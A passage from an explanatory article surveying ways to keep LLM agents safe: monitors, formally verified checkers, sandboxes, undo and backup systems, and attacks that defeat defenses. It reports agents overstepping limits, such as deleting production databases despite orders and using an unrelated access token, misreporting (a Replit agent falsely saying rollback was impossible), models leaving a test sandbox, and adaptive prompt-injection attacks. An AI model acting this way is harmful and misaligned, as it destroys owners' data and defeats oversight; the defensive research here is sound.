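Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

| Monitor | Runs that became unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
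| Stop if the chance of staying safe is below 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop if it is below 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn if it is below 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at the strict threshold removed nearly all unsafe runs but also more than four-fifths of the completed tasks. The warning seems to be a better tradeoff, but an agent can ignore it, and one run in seven still became unsafe.

The second test used a driving simulator and software that contains no language model. ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.7 seconds ahead. That longest warning came at a threshold of 70%, where the monitor also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At 30%, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.8 seconds ahead, and the shortest was too late to be of any use.

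The method can in principle statistically guarantee the accuracy of the calculated risk. To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the household models would need between 530 and 100,000 recorded runs, depending on the task. The researchers used 30 for each, and say they wanted to test whether the warnings were useful rather than certify the models. Even with enough runs, a 10-point margin of error would be far too large for an agent that deletes a home directory once in 10,000 sessions.

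The guarantee would also not cover errors in the list of facts. In the July deletions, the danger came from a mismatch between the `$HOME` value the agent had set and the one the shell used. Unless an expert had included that mismatch in the list, the safe and the destructive cleanup would have counted as the same state, and no number of recorded runs would have distinguished them.

ProbGuard learns its model before deployment and doesn't change it afterward. AgentGuard (Koohestani, 2025), a proof of concept, updates its model as the agent works. The model is a Markov decision process, which separates the agent's choice of action from the uncertain result of that action. A model checker can then calculate the highest probability of an outcome over all the choices in the model, regardless of how often the agent has made each one. Koohestani connected AgentGuard to an agent that repairs software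 bugs, where it could estimate the chance of a successful repair and detect loops, but did not report any safety results. A model that learns during use also has the least data on actions the agent has rarely or never taken, such as deleting a home directory for the first time.

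## Fourth position: prove properties of the software around the model

A statistical limit weakens when the work changes, and the developer has to renew it for each new model. People who hold the fourth position want a guarantee that does not depend on how the model behaves. Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never output a destructive command. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that the randomness of language models violates the assumptions of classical verification methods. But a model only outputs text. Other software turns that text into actions, and that software can be simple enough to prove what it will do with any text.

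Such a proof covers every output, whatever the cause of a dangerous command, and it remains valid when the developer replaces the model.

### The enforcement pattern

In most of these methods, the agent has no direct access to whatever needs protecting. Each action it proposes goes to a small trusted program, the checker, which checks the action against a specification and either allows or refuses it.

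Suppose a company has the policy "no production table is dropped without an approved change request". A production table is a named set of database records that the live business depends on, and dropping it deletes the table and its contents. A change request is a form on which a colleague has to approve the change.

To turn the policy into a rule, someone has to decide how to recognize a production table and which approvals count. Here, each table has a label for its environment, and an approval covers one named table and one use. The rule can then be written in Cedar, an open-source policy language from Amazon Web Services. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, a Cedar rule permits or forbids an action by someone on some resource, with optional conditions:

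```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"dropTable", resource)
when   { resource.environment == "production" }
unless { context has approvedTable &&
         context.approvedTable == resource };
```

If the agent tries to drop a table called `orders`, the check runs as follows:

1. The harness sends the proposed call to the checker instead of the database.
2. Trusted code looks up the label of `orders` and searches the company's records for an unused approval that names it. The model's own statement that someone approved the change counts for nothing.
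3. If the table is a production table and there is no such approval, the checker refuses and tells the agent why.
4. Otherwise, the checker marks any approval as used, records the call and sends it to the database.

The property to prove is that whenever the agent drops a production table, someone has already approved dropping that table, and no other drop has used that approval. The proof is by induction on the number of actions. The property holds before the agent has done anything. Each action runs only if the checker finds that the property will still hold afterwards, so the property holds after any number of actions. The proof allows for any model output, so it doesn't require knowing how likely each output is.

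### What the proof assumes

The checker must intercept every relevant action. If the agent can run shell commands and knows the database password, it can write a short script that connects to the database directly. The usual remedy is to give the password only to the checker. Interception can also be incomplete in products. Progent, a rule enforcer described below, can run as a proxy between an agent and its outside tools, but in that mode it does not intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools.

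The labels must also be right. If someone mislabels `orders` as a test table, the checker will let the agent drop it. One precaution is to treat every unlabeled table as a production table. A rule about production data would have saved Bruno Lemos's database in July only if the checker had looked up which database the agent's tests reached.

Finally, the checker must be correct, and its information must still be true when the action runs. A colleague could withdraw the approval between the check and the drop. The proof for Agent-C, another system described below, rules this out by assuming that no other process changes the data.

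Even when all these assumptions hold, the property covers only the actions that the rule forbids. A rule against dropping tables, for example, does not stop an agent from deleting every row of `orders`. A later section discusses whether people can write rules without such gaps.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A program can open a file or a network connection only through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and a sandbox makes the kernel block some of these requests. As OpenAI described it in February 2026, the Codex sandbox uses Seatbelt on a Mac, where it is built into the operating system. On Linux, it combines seccomp, which limits the kinds of request a program can make, with Landlock, which limits the files the program can reach. Windows users can choose between a native sandbox and the Linux one. In the cloud version, the agent works in an isolated container on OpenAI's servers.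 By default, both the local and cloud versions block network access and confine file edits to the workspace.

The great strength of a sandbox is that it intercepts nearly every action. It doesn't have to recognize every spelling of `rm -rf`, because a script that deletes files has to make the same requests to the kernel as the command does.

OpenAI presents the sandbox as a way to reduce risk and does not claim a proof. There is no published violation rate, although the search mentioned earlier found no July deletions with the protections on. Commands can fail inside the sandbox, and the user can then approve running them outside it with full access. In the OpenAI snapshot described earlier, about 7% of actions ran outside the sandbox after the automatic reviewer had approved them, so their safety depended on the reviewer's judgment.

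A sandbox also controls access to files and network addresses, not to production tables or change requests. It can block all access to a remote database, but if it allows the connection, it can't distinguish a command that reads the `orders` table from one that drops it, because that requires a checker that interprets the tool call.

### Policy languages and rule enforcers

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) defines rules that each have a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when a coding agent is about to run Python, a rule can check whether the code contains a destructive command and, if so, ask the user. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or have a language model reconsider the plan.

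The researchers gave a coding agent 750 risky requests in 25 categories. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and their handwritten rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The figure is 91% without two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the requested flaw. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless. The agent refused all 30 requests to delete sensitive files, so the experiment did not test how well the rules catch deletions.

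AgentSpec's rules prevented every hazard in tests with a simulated household robot, but the completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating a rule's conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a typical run of the coding agent. AgentSpec defines precisely what its rules mean but does not include a proof that the checker follows that definition.

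*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a proof about how permissions change. A language model reads the user's request and writes a list of allowed tool calls, such as reading the 20 most recent emails. The checker blocks everything else. As the agent learns more, the language model can propose a new list. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, then looks for a call that the new list allows and the old one does not. If no such call exists, the new list takes effect automatically. Otherwise, someone has to approve it.

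Every automatic change from a list P to a list P′ satisfies A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that P allows. The agent's permissions can never grow without approval, even if an attacker has manipulated the language model that writes the lists. In tests, only 6% of updates needed approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions meant to redirect an agent doing banking, email and similar tasks. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little change in task success. For this test, they approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the lists, no attack succeeded.

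The proof does not establish that the lists are good. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend heavily on correct and complete policies. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) reran the automatic version on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a smaller model, and attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time, down from 46.5%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved requests such as "pay the bill, like last month", which don't name an account, so a list written from them cannot fix the recipient. Success on harmless tasks fell by 16.7 percentage points, though there were only 16 tasks and the researchers were comparing Progent with their own system.

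That system, NOMOS, writes its rules once, from the company's policy document, and uses no language model while the agent works. The share of state-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark described earlier, and from 30.8% to 6.9% on the retail tasks. Task success stayed the same or improved, and each check took microseconds. The checker can't allow a call that its rules forbid, so the remaining violations presumably come from differences between those rules and the reference version of the policy that Yu and colleagues used for scoring.

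Rules can also depend on the current state of the data. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) puts a read-only check in front of every tool that changes an airline's database. The check on cancellations, for example, reads the reservation and determines whether the policy allows canceling it. According to Yu and colleagues, four handwritten checks raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%. Such checks can help with ordinary work because a refusal gives the agent a chance to correct its mistake before the database changes.

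### Rules over sequences of actions

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what happened before it. The change-request rule is an example, since approval must come first. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules of this kind. In its notation, the core of the example would be

Before(drop(x), production(x), approve(y), x = y).

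This means whenever the agent drops a production table x, an approval of x must appear earlier in the record. Agent-C adds each proposed call to the record of past calls and uses an SMT solver to check whether the longer record can still satisfy all the rules. If it can't, the model has to write a different call. With open-weight models, Agent-C can discard just the part of the call that breaks the rules while the model is still writing it.

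Kamath and colleagues prove that if the record satisfies the specification, it still does so after any call that Agent-C allows. Rules about future actions are harder to enforce. Agent-C can express the rule that an agent must close every file it opens, but no checker can force the model to do so. Agent-C can only block a call that would make compliance impossible, and report an error if the agent stops before doing something the rules require. For irreversible actions, it is therefore better to require a backup before the deletion than after it.

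In tests on τ-bench, every run with Agent-C followed the policy. The table shows the results for two models that are now old.

| Model and tasks | Runs that followed the policy, unguarded | Tasks completed within the policy, unguarded | Tasks completed within the policy, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
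| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

The gains in task success come partly from how success is defined, because a task that the agent completed by breaking the policy counts as a failure. The theorem predicts the perfect compliance observed, so this result is mainly evidence that the program works as designed. With the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, runs took 44% longer with the guard than without one.

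Much of that delay may be avoidable. *Agentproof* (2026) finds that a simple monitor that tracks only which of a few states each rule is in can handle all 15 practical safety policies in its evaluation. A monitor for the change-request rule needs two states per table, "approved" and "not approved".

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) goes further by proving the checker itself correct. The checker is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs. It refuses an action if information is missing. Two of its other features are particularly useful for irreversible actions. A user's confirmation is valid only once, for one exact action in one exact state of the data. The checker also records an action before sending it, so if a payment times out and nobody knows whether it went through, the agent can't simply pay again.

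On τ²-bench, five small Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid when they had no guard, and none with LeanGuard. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard only refused the call, and to 70.9% when it also explained which rule the call had broken. But a language model judge still found violations of the written policy in 6.5% of the runs with explanations, compared with 9.7% without a guard. Some of these may be the judge's mistakes, and others involve requirements that the Lean rules do not cover.

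Success on harmless tasks fell much further on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, dropping from 53.1% to 12.5%. Sankar and colleagues had given the agent permission to read but not to change anything. Success did not fall in telecom, where the harmless tasks require no changes, so the loss comes mainly from withholding permissions rather than from the checking itself. LeanGuard also blocked general shell commands because it could not model their effects, which would rule out much of what a coding agent does.

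Existing benchmarks are a poor test of sequence rules. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applied such rules to recorded runs from the AgentDojo and STAC benchmarks. The records mostly lack approvals and timestamps, so a list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) comes closer to the table example, with a monitor that guards approval, the creation of a restore point and a destructive repair. It reports only four single runs, which demonstrate the mechanism but can't measure how often it fails.

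### Typed capabilities

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a system built on the programming language Scala 3. The agent writes short programs instead of separate tool calls, and a compiler rejects any program that could exceed its permissions.

A capability is a value that a program must hold to access something, such as a file. In many programming languages, each function has a type that describes what it takes in and what it returns. Scala's experimental capture checking adds the capabilities that the function can use. For example, if f is a file, a function that takes text and writes it to f has the type `String ->{f} Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function with a plain arrow, `->`, uses no capabilities, so it can compute a result but cannot write a file or send a message.

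Suppose the agent has to summarize a confidential contract. TACIT handles the task as follows:

1. The library returns the contract in a sealed container called `Classified`. The agent can process the contents only by handing the container a function with a plain arrow.
2. The agent writes a program that passes in a function which copies the contract to f.
3. The compiler works out that the function uses f, so its type is `String ->{f} Unit`. The container requires a function that uses nothing. The types don't match, and the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs.
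4. The agent reads the error message and tries again, for example by sending the sealed contract to a trusted model that returns a sealed summary. The user can read the summary, but the agent cannot.

The same mechanism limits how long access lasts. A program can request access to a folder for one block of code. If it tries to save that access for later, the compiler rejects the program because the saved value's type includes a capability that doesn't exist outside the block. A "safe mode" also bans language features that could hide a capability from the compiler, such as unchecked type conversions.

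An ordinary sandbox cannot enforce the rule about the contract, because the agent is allowed to read the file and to contact the company that runs the model. The leak occurs when the agent sends data from the file to that company, and nobody can undo it.

Odersky and colleagues tested whether agents can work this way. The table shows the share of τ²-bench tasks that each model completed, averaged over ten runs per task.

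| Model | Airline, ordinary tool calls | Airline, TACIT | Retail, ordinary tool calls | Retail, TACIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

The small gains may come from the compiler's error messages and more clearly formatted tool results. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% without it, a difference of five problems. Compiling a program usually took less than a second, and between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed another attempt.

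To test for leaks, the researchers gave two models 131 tasks each in a project with secret files. Most tasks included planted instructions, and in 11 the user's own request was malicious. Neither model leaked anything with sealed containers. Without them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 tasks and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. Claude still completed 99.2% of the legitimate tasks when using sealed containers.

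TACIT offers less protection against deletion. Access to a folder includes the ability to delete files in it, so a developer who wants to prevent that has to give the agent a more limited capability. The library does reject paths outside the folder, but at run time rather than at compile time. This check would have stopped a program that used TACIT's file functions from deleting a home directory outside its folder. But if the developer had allowed the agent to run `rm`, TACIT would not have controlled what `rm` deleted. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox.

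### Flaws in the enforcement software

Checkers are software and can have bugs themselves. A sandbox relies on an operating-system kernel with millions of lines of code, and TACIT relies on the whole Scala compiler. Computer-checked proofs exist for the core of Scala's capture checking, but nobody has yet proved that safe mode provides everything TACIT needs from it. This is a practical concern, because OpenAI models left an isolated test environment in July 2026.

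The best reply is to make the part that must be correct very small and prove it correct. For LeanGuard, for example, Sankar and colleagues define the meaning of the rules both as a program that evaluates them and as a separate mathematical definition. They prove that the two agree for every possible history of actions. Lean checks the proofs when it builds the policy, so they add no delay to individual calls. A script rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The rules for all three τ²-bench domains total 583 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon. Cedar follows a similar approach, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes it as formally verified.

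These proofs do not cover the code that intercepts calls and looks up labels. A mistake there, like a fault in a shared model, can affect every agent that uses the checker, but it is easier to repair. A deterministic checker gives the same answer whenever it receives the same call and data, so a developer can reproduce a wrong decision, correct the code and replay old calls to see what else changes. Retraining a model to avoid one bad command is not certain to work and may change the model's behavior elsewhere.

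## Fifth position: make actions reversible

Even a formally verified checker allows whatever its rules fail to forbid. Proponents of the fifth position expect some failures to get past every safeguard, so they want a guarantee about what the owner can recover afterwards. They see this as ordinary engineering. Databases and file systems have long kept logs, old versions and backups because people and ordinary programs also delete the wrong things.

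In *Remediation*, Vanlightly concludes from two incidents in 2025 that recovery from an agent's mistakes may need separate systems set up in advance. In the first, an agent from the company Replit deleted a production database after its owner, Jason Lemkin, had told it to change nothing. The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and got his data back. In the second, Google's Gemini CLI agent failed to create a folder but treated the command as successful. It then moved the user's files one by one to the missing folder, which destroyed them. It could not undo the damage because its record of where the files were was wrong. Vanlightly argues that an agent in this state may make things worse if it attempts the repair.

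### Expected unrecoverable losses

Suppose an agent takes N actions, each fails with probability p, and the owner can recover from a share r of the failures. The expected number of unrecoverable losses is

N · p · (1 − r).

With a million actions and p = 0.0001, the owner should expect 100 failures. If r is 99%, only one of them causes a permanent loss. Without recovery, the agent would have to be a hundred times more reliable to achieve the same result.

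A high r is also much easier to demonstrate than a low p, which can take millions of trials without a failure. By the rule of three, about 300 successful restoration drills in a row are enough to support an r of at least 99%, provided that the drills resemble real failures.

But r is an average over different kinds of failure. If 5 of the 100 failures are emails to the wrong person, r can't exceed 95%, however good the backups are. Failed recoveries can also cluster. If the backup system has been broken for a month, every deletion that month is permanent.

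The formula also treats a recovered failure as causing no loss, but an owner who restores an hourly snapshot loses half an hour of work on average, plus the restoration time.

### How undo works

A *snapshot* is a copy of the data from before the action. *CoAgent* (2026) builds this into every tool an agent can use. For a command that drops a database, the tool has three parts:

1. The "prepare" part saves the structure of the database and all its rows.
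2. The "exec" part drops the database.
3. The "reverse" part is a script that can rebuild the database from the saved copy.

The copy has to come before the drop, because the drop destroys the information needed to reverse it. CoAgent discards the copy once the session's changes become final, so undoing a mistake discovered later requires an ordinary backup.

With *soft deletion*, the service marks the data as deleted and hides it, but purges it only after a fixed period. Until then, the owner can restore the data by removing the mark. The period has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a mistake. A 48-hour period would not help if data is deleted on Friday evening and nobody notices until Monday.

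*Staged changes* wait in a list and take effect only when someone approves them or a delay runs out. Until then, the owner can see what would change and discard any part of it without having to undo anything.

A *compensating action* offsets an earlier one that has already taken effect. In the saga pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987, a developer pairs each step of a long job with a step that compensates for it. If an agent has booked a hotel and a car and then cannot get a flight, the software cancels the car and then the hotel. This may not fully restore the original situation, since the hotel may keep a cancellation fee. According to *POLAR* (2026), a system called SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating steps when it plans the job. A mistake by the model could then spoil both the job and its recovery.

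Many outside services offer no way to reverse a request. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that they provide an "undo" call for each ordinary call and state how long it remains valid. If one service relies on several others, the earliest deadline would apply to the whole request.

### Tests of undo for agents

In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed early on that software should let the agent act and give the user a way to undo the action. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to predict it from code. They also pointed out that undo depends on access. Someone with full control of a file system can restore it, but a program that works through a Gmail account may have to save its own copy of an email before deleting it.

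Later systems combine undo with delay. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy of the workspace, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. At the end, Cordon checks everything together and either applies the changes and sends the messages or discards them all.

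One of their test cases was a cleanup command that deleted a large number of files inside the project folder. A sandbox would allow this because the agent has permission to write there. Cordon counted the pending deletions and discarded them because they exceeded its limit. It stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while a set of checks modeled on existing defenses stopped it in 14. Chen and colleagues wrote the workflows themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how Cordon would handle the failures users will meet.

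They also tested rollback on five scripted failures, with three trials of each. After rolling back, they compared the files with the original state and checked whether the agent could continue its work.

| Method | Differences left behind (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| `git restore` or `git reset` | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| `git reset` followed by `git clean` | 0 | 12 of 15 |

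The version-control tool Git did poorly because `git restore` and `git reset` leave behind new files that Git was not tracking. Deleting those files fixed most cases, but Git did not restore changed file permissions. A developer who relies on Git to undo an agent's work may therefore find some changes still in place.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts actions by whether the software can reverse or postpone them. In the paper's example, an agent books a trip and emails a confirmation. The bookings go through immediately because the software can cancel them. The software queues the email and notifies the agent that the email is queued. If a booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

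To test this, they had jobs fail in five different ways, 100 times each, and counted how often an email went out that should not have.

| Method | Wrong emails sent (of 500) |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating actions only | 400 |
| Restart from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with email wrongly labeled as reversible | 300 |

Two older methods that also hold the email back scored zero too. The counts are all multiples of 100, and the two middle methods failed in four and two of the five situations respectively, so the experiment is closer to five tests than to 500. It still clearly shows why an undo mechanism cannot replace a delay for actions like these, and how much depends on someone labeling each action correctly.

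Recovery of ordinary work is less certain. Mohammadi and colleagues gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing in simulated retail tasks with GPT-4.1, an older model. With Atomix, 17 of 30 tasks (57%) ended correctly and left no stray effects. Restarting from checkpoints did about as well, with 16 (53%), while the other methods succeeded on 0% to 7% of tasks. The fault rate was deliberately extreme, so 57% is not an estimate of r for a real product.

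Restoring an old state can also destroy valid work done since then. If an agent deletes a table at noon and the owner restores last night's database, the morning's orders disappear. Before allowing a rollback, *DART* (2026) checks whether it would damage later work that has to be kept. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that the problem is harder when several agents work at once, because reversing one agent's changes may require coordinating with the others.

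Few systems have any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on agents with lasting memory and state, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) found that the standard labels in the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools, do not fully describe any of the transaction features needed for safe recovery.

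### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and payments. In April 2026, an agent deleted its production database. The founder describes the sequence in a post written more than 30 hours later (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*):

1. The coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it encountered a mismatch between credentials.
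2. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data.
3. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains.
4. It sent Railway one deletion request. The volume held the production data, and Railway deleted it immediately.

The backups disappeared with the volume, and the latest copy that Crane could restore was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct them from payment records, calendars and emails.

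Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the company later recovered the database with all the customer's data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery, so accounts of a permanent loss are out of date.

Crane and Railway disagree about the backups. Crane quotes a statement in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite. They also disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions, but both say that this token could delete the production volume.

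Railway already let users undo deletions for 48 hours, but only those made through its website. The agent used the API, where deletion was immediate. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to the API and also delays the deletion of backups. Even with r at 100% for the data, restoring it could not undo the disruption to the rental companies that Saturday.

### The Swedish television season

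In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige* about a month before its premiere. Its unnamed sources said that the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to the server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but knew nothing about an agent.

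TV4's program director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent had acted on its own and said the big problem was a backup that did not work. Landymore (2026) noted in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that Lindqvist's statement did not fully rule out a role for AI. Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that by October 19 TV4 had investigated and attributed the deletion to human error, with no AI involved.

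The case is therefore a good example of a failed recovery, but poor evidence of how often agents delete things. The raw footage survived, so the editors can edit the season again, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. A test restore might have revealed the broken backup while the finished edit still existed.

### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

The agent's credentials must not give it access to the means of recovery. At PocketOS, one token could delete the data and at least hide the backups. When the same action causes a failure and disables recovery, r in the formula falls toward zero.

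This condition applies to every credential the agent can find, including ones nobody meant to give it. It covers more than deleting backups, because an agent can also make a loss permanent by emptying the trash, shortening the retention period or turning off the backup schedule. Git history stored only in the project folder is also vulnerable, since `rm -rf` on the home directory deletes it along with the files.

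A separate server can collect the backup copies using its own login, so that the agent's machine has no credentials to access them. The storage service can also block anyone from deleting a copy before a set date. The owner should keep several versions, because otherwise, if the agent corrupts a file, the next backup will overwrite the last good copy.

### Actions with no undo

Backups cannot undo some effects. Getting a payment refunded depends on the recipient or the bank. An agent can send a correction after a message, but the recipient has still read the original. Changing a leaked password stops people from using it, but not from using data they have already copied. A robot that cuts a part too short has ruined it. *Revisable by Design* (2026) also counts an action as irreversible if compensating for it would cost too much.

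For these actions, the owner can still limit the damage or catch the mistake before it takes effect.

*Delay* gives the owner time to cancel. CoAgent holds back emails and payments until all agents earlier in the queue have finished. Delay helps only if someone checks during the wait or a later step reveals the mistake. It also cannot guarantee that two irreversible actions happen together. If Atomix releases a payment and then fails to send the accompanying email, it can only report that half of the job is done.

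*Caps* limit the damage whatever the agent does. An agent with a prepaid card that allows $200 a day can lose at most $6,000 in 30 days. The owner has to cap the combined spending of all agents, because 50 such agents could lose $10,000 in a day. Patil and colleagues suggest a stricter version for email, in which the agent can read messages but not send them.

A *second approver* can review actions that cannot be made reversible. *Parallax* (2026), which takes a snapshot before every destructive action, recommends human approval for irreversible actions that affect outside systems. This works best if such actions are rare, because frequent requests cause approval fatigue.

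Actions that cannot be undone may well be rare. Suppose that 2,000 of the million actions in the earlier example are irreversible payments and messages, and that all actions fail at the same rate. The owner should then expect 0.2 permanent failures among those 2,000 and about one among the rest. A person could review 2,000 actions in a year, at about eight per working day, but nobody could review a million.

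## Does a measured failure rate hold against an attacker?

A working backup helps whether a mistake or an attacker caused the deletion, but a measured failure rate describes only the cases in the test. Someone who plants instructions in an email, a web page or a file will choose whatever text makes the agent fail.

### Averages and worst cases

Suppose that an agent that reads a text x takes a harmful action with probability f(x). A test that draws each text with probability P(x) estimates the average,

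Σₓ P(x) f(x).

An attacker looks for the text x, among those they can plant, with the highest failure probability f(x). If an agent always obeys one particular text in a million and ignores the rest, its average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who finds that text succeeds every time. The same text will probably also work on other people's agents that run the same model, since they share its weights. Statistical bounds that assume exchangeability don't cover this case, because the attacker's texts don't come from the same distribution as the calibration cases.

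Attackers can also retry, and small chances compound over attempts as they do over actions. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent attempts.

An attacker who learns from failed attempts succeeds more often than this calculation suggests. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had a language model attack one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, either through independent attempts or by writing each attempt after being given the result of the previous one. With the same number of attempts, the attacking model succeeded more often when it was given the results, and its lead grew as the number of attempts rose.

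### The elicitation theorem

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect that an attacker can find a text that works. They treat the model as a mixture of two components,

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before the model reads anything. In a well-trained model, α is tiny. But a prompt s changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes a belief, so the odds in favor of the bad component become

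[α / (1 − α)] × [P₋(s) / P₊(s)].

The attacker writes sentences that P₋ would be likely to produce and P₊ would not. If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then n sentences multiply them by e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any α above zero. The theorem states that some prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences makes the whole model behave about as badly as P₋, with ε as the margin of error on a scale from −1 to 1.

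With α at one in a billion, β = 5 and ε = 0.1, five sentences are enough. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer raises that number by only about 1.4. If the assumptions hold, training that lowers a failure rate therefore protects less against an attacker than the rate suggests.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat, now an old model. They fine-tuned a copy to behave badly and prompted the original with the copy's sentences. The original began to behave badly after a few sentences, and an instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence.

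The paper's abstract applies the result to any behavior with a nonzero probability, within the limits of its framework. Those limits exclude, for example, a model that ignores its prompt and writes a bad sentence one time in a million. The behavior has a nonzero probability, yet no prompt can make it more likely. The theorem requires a component that stays bad after every possible prompt and remains distinguishable from the good one however long the prompt gets. It also requires the model to treat every sentence as evidence about which component to follow. A model that learns to disregard suspicious sentences, or that can return to good behavior partway through, may not fit the theorem's mixture of components.

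Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture is only one way to model such behavior. They show that the attacker's text has to grow in proportion to the length of any trusted instructions before it. Their result covers only what the model writes, so a checker outside the model can still refuse the resulting tool call.

*Mission Impossible* (2024) proves a similar theorem from a different assumption, that the attacker can move the model's output a limited distance toward harmful answers. Experiments are still needed to show that a particular agent has a weakness an attacker could find with reasonable effort, because neither theorem establishes this.

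### Attacks that adapt to the defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that low measured rates can mislead. The researchers attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, using a method chosen for each defense. Each automated method repeatedly generates a batch of attacks, scores the results, and uses the best attacks to write the next batch. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers.

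Most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time. Two of them add instructions or markings to help the model distinguish the user's request from other text. Fixed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Attacks got past three of the four separate detectors more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time.

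On a subset of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human attackers together succeeded in all. A defense that withstands an automated attack may therefore fail against people.

Nasr and colleagues made the tests hard for the defenses by giving attackers large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, access to the detector's confidence score, which an outsider might not see. Many of the defenses were small classifiers or additions to models that are now old. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence about current agents, but the jump from 1% to 95% on the same defense is a strong reason to distrust any rate measured with a fixed list of attacks.

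### Training against a learning attacker

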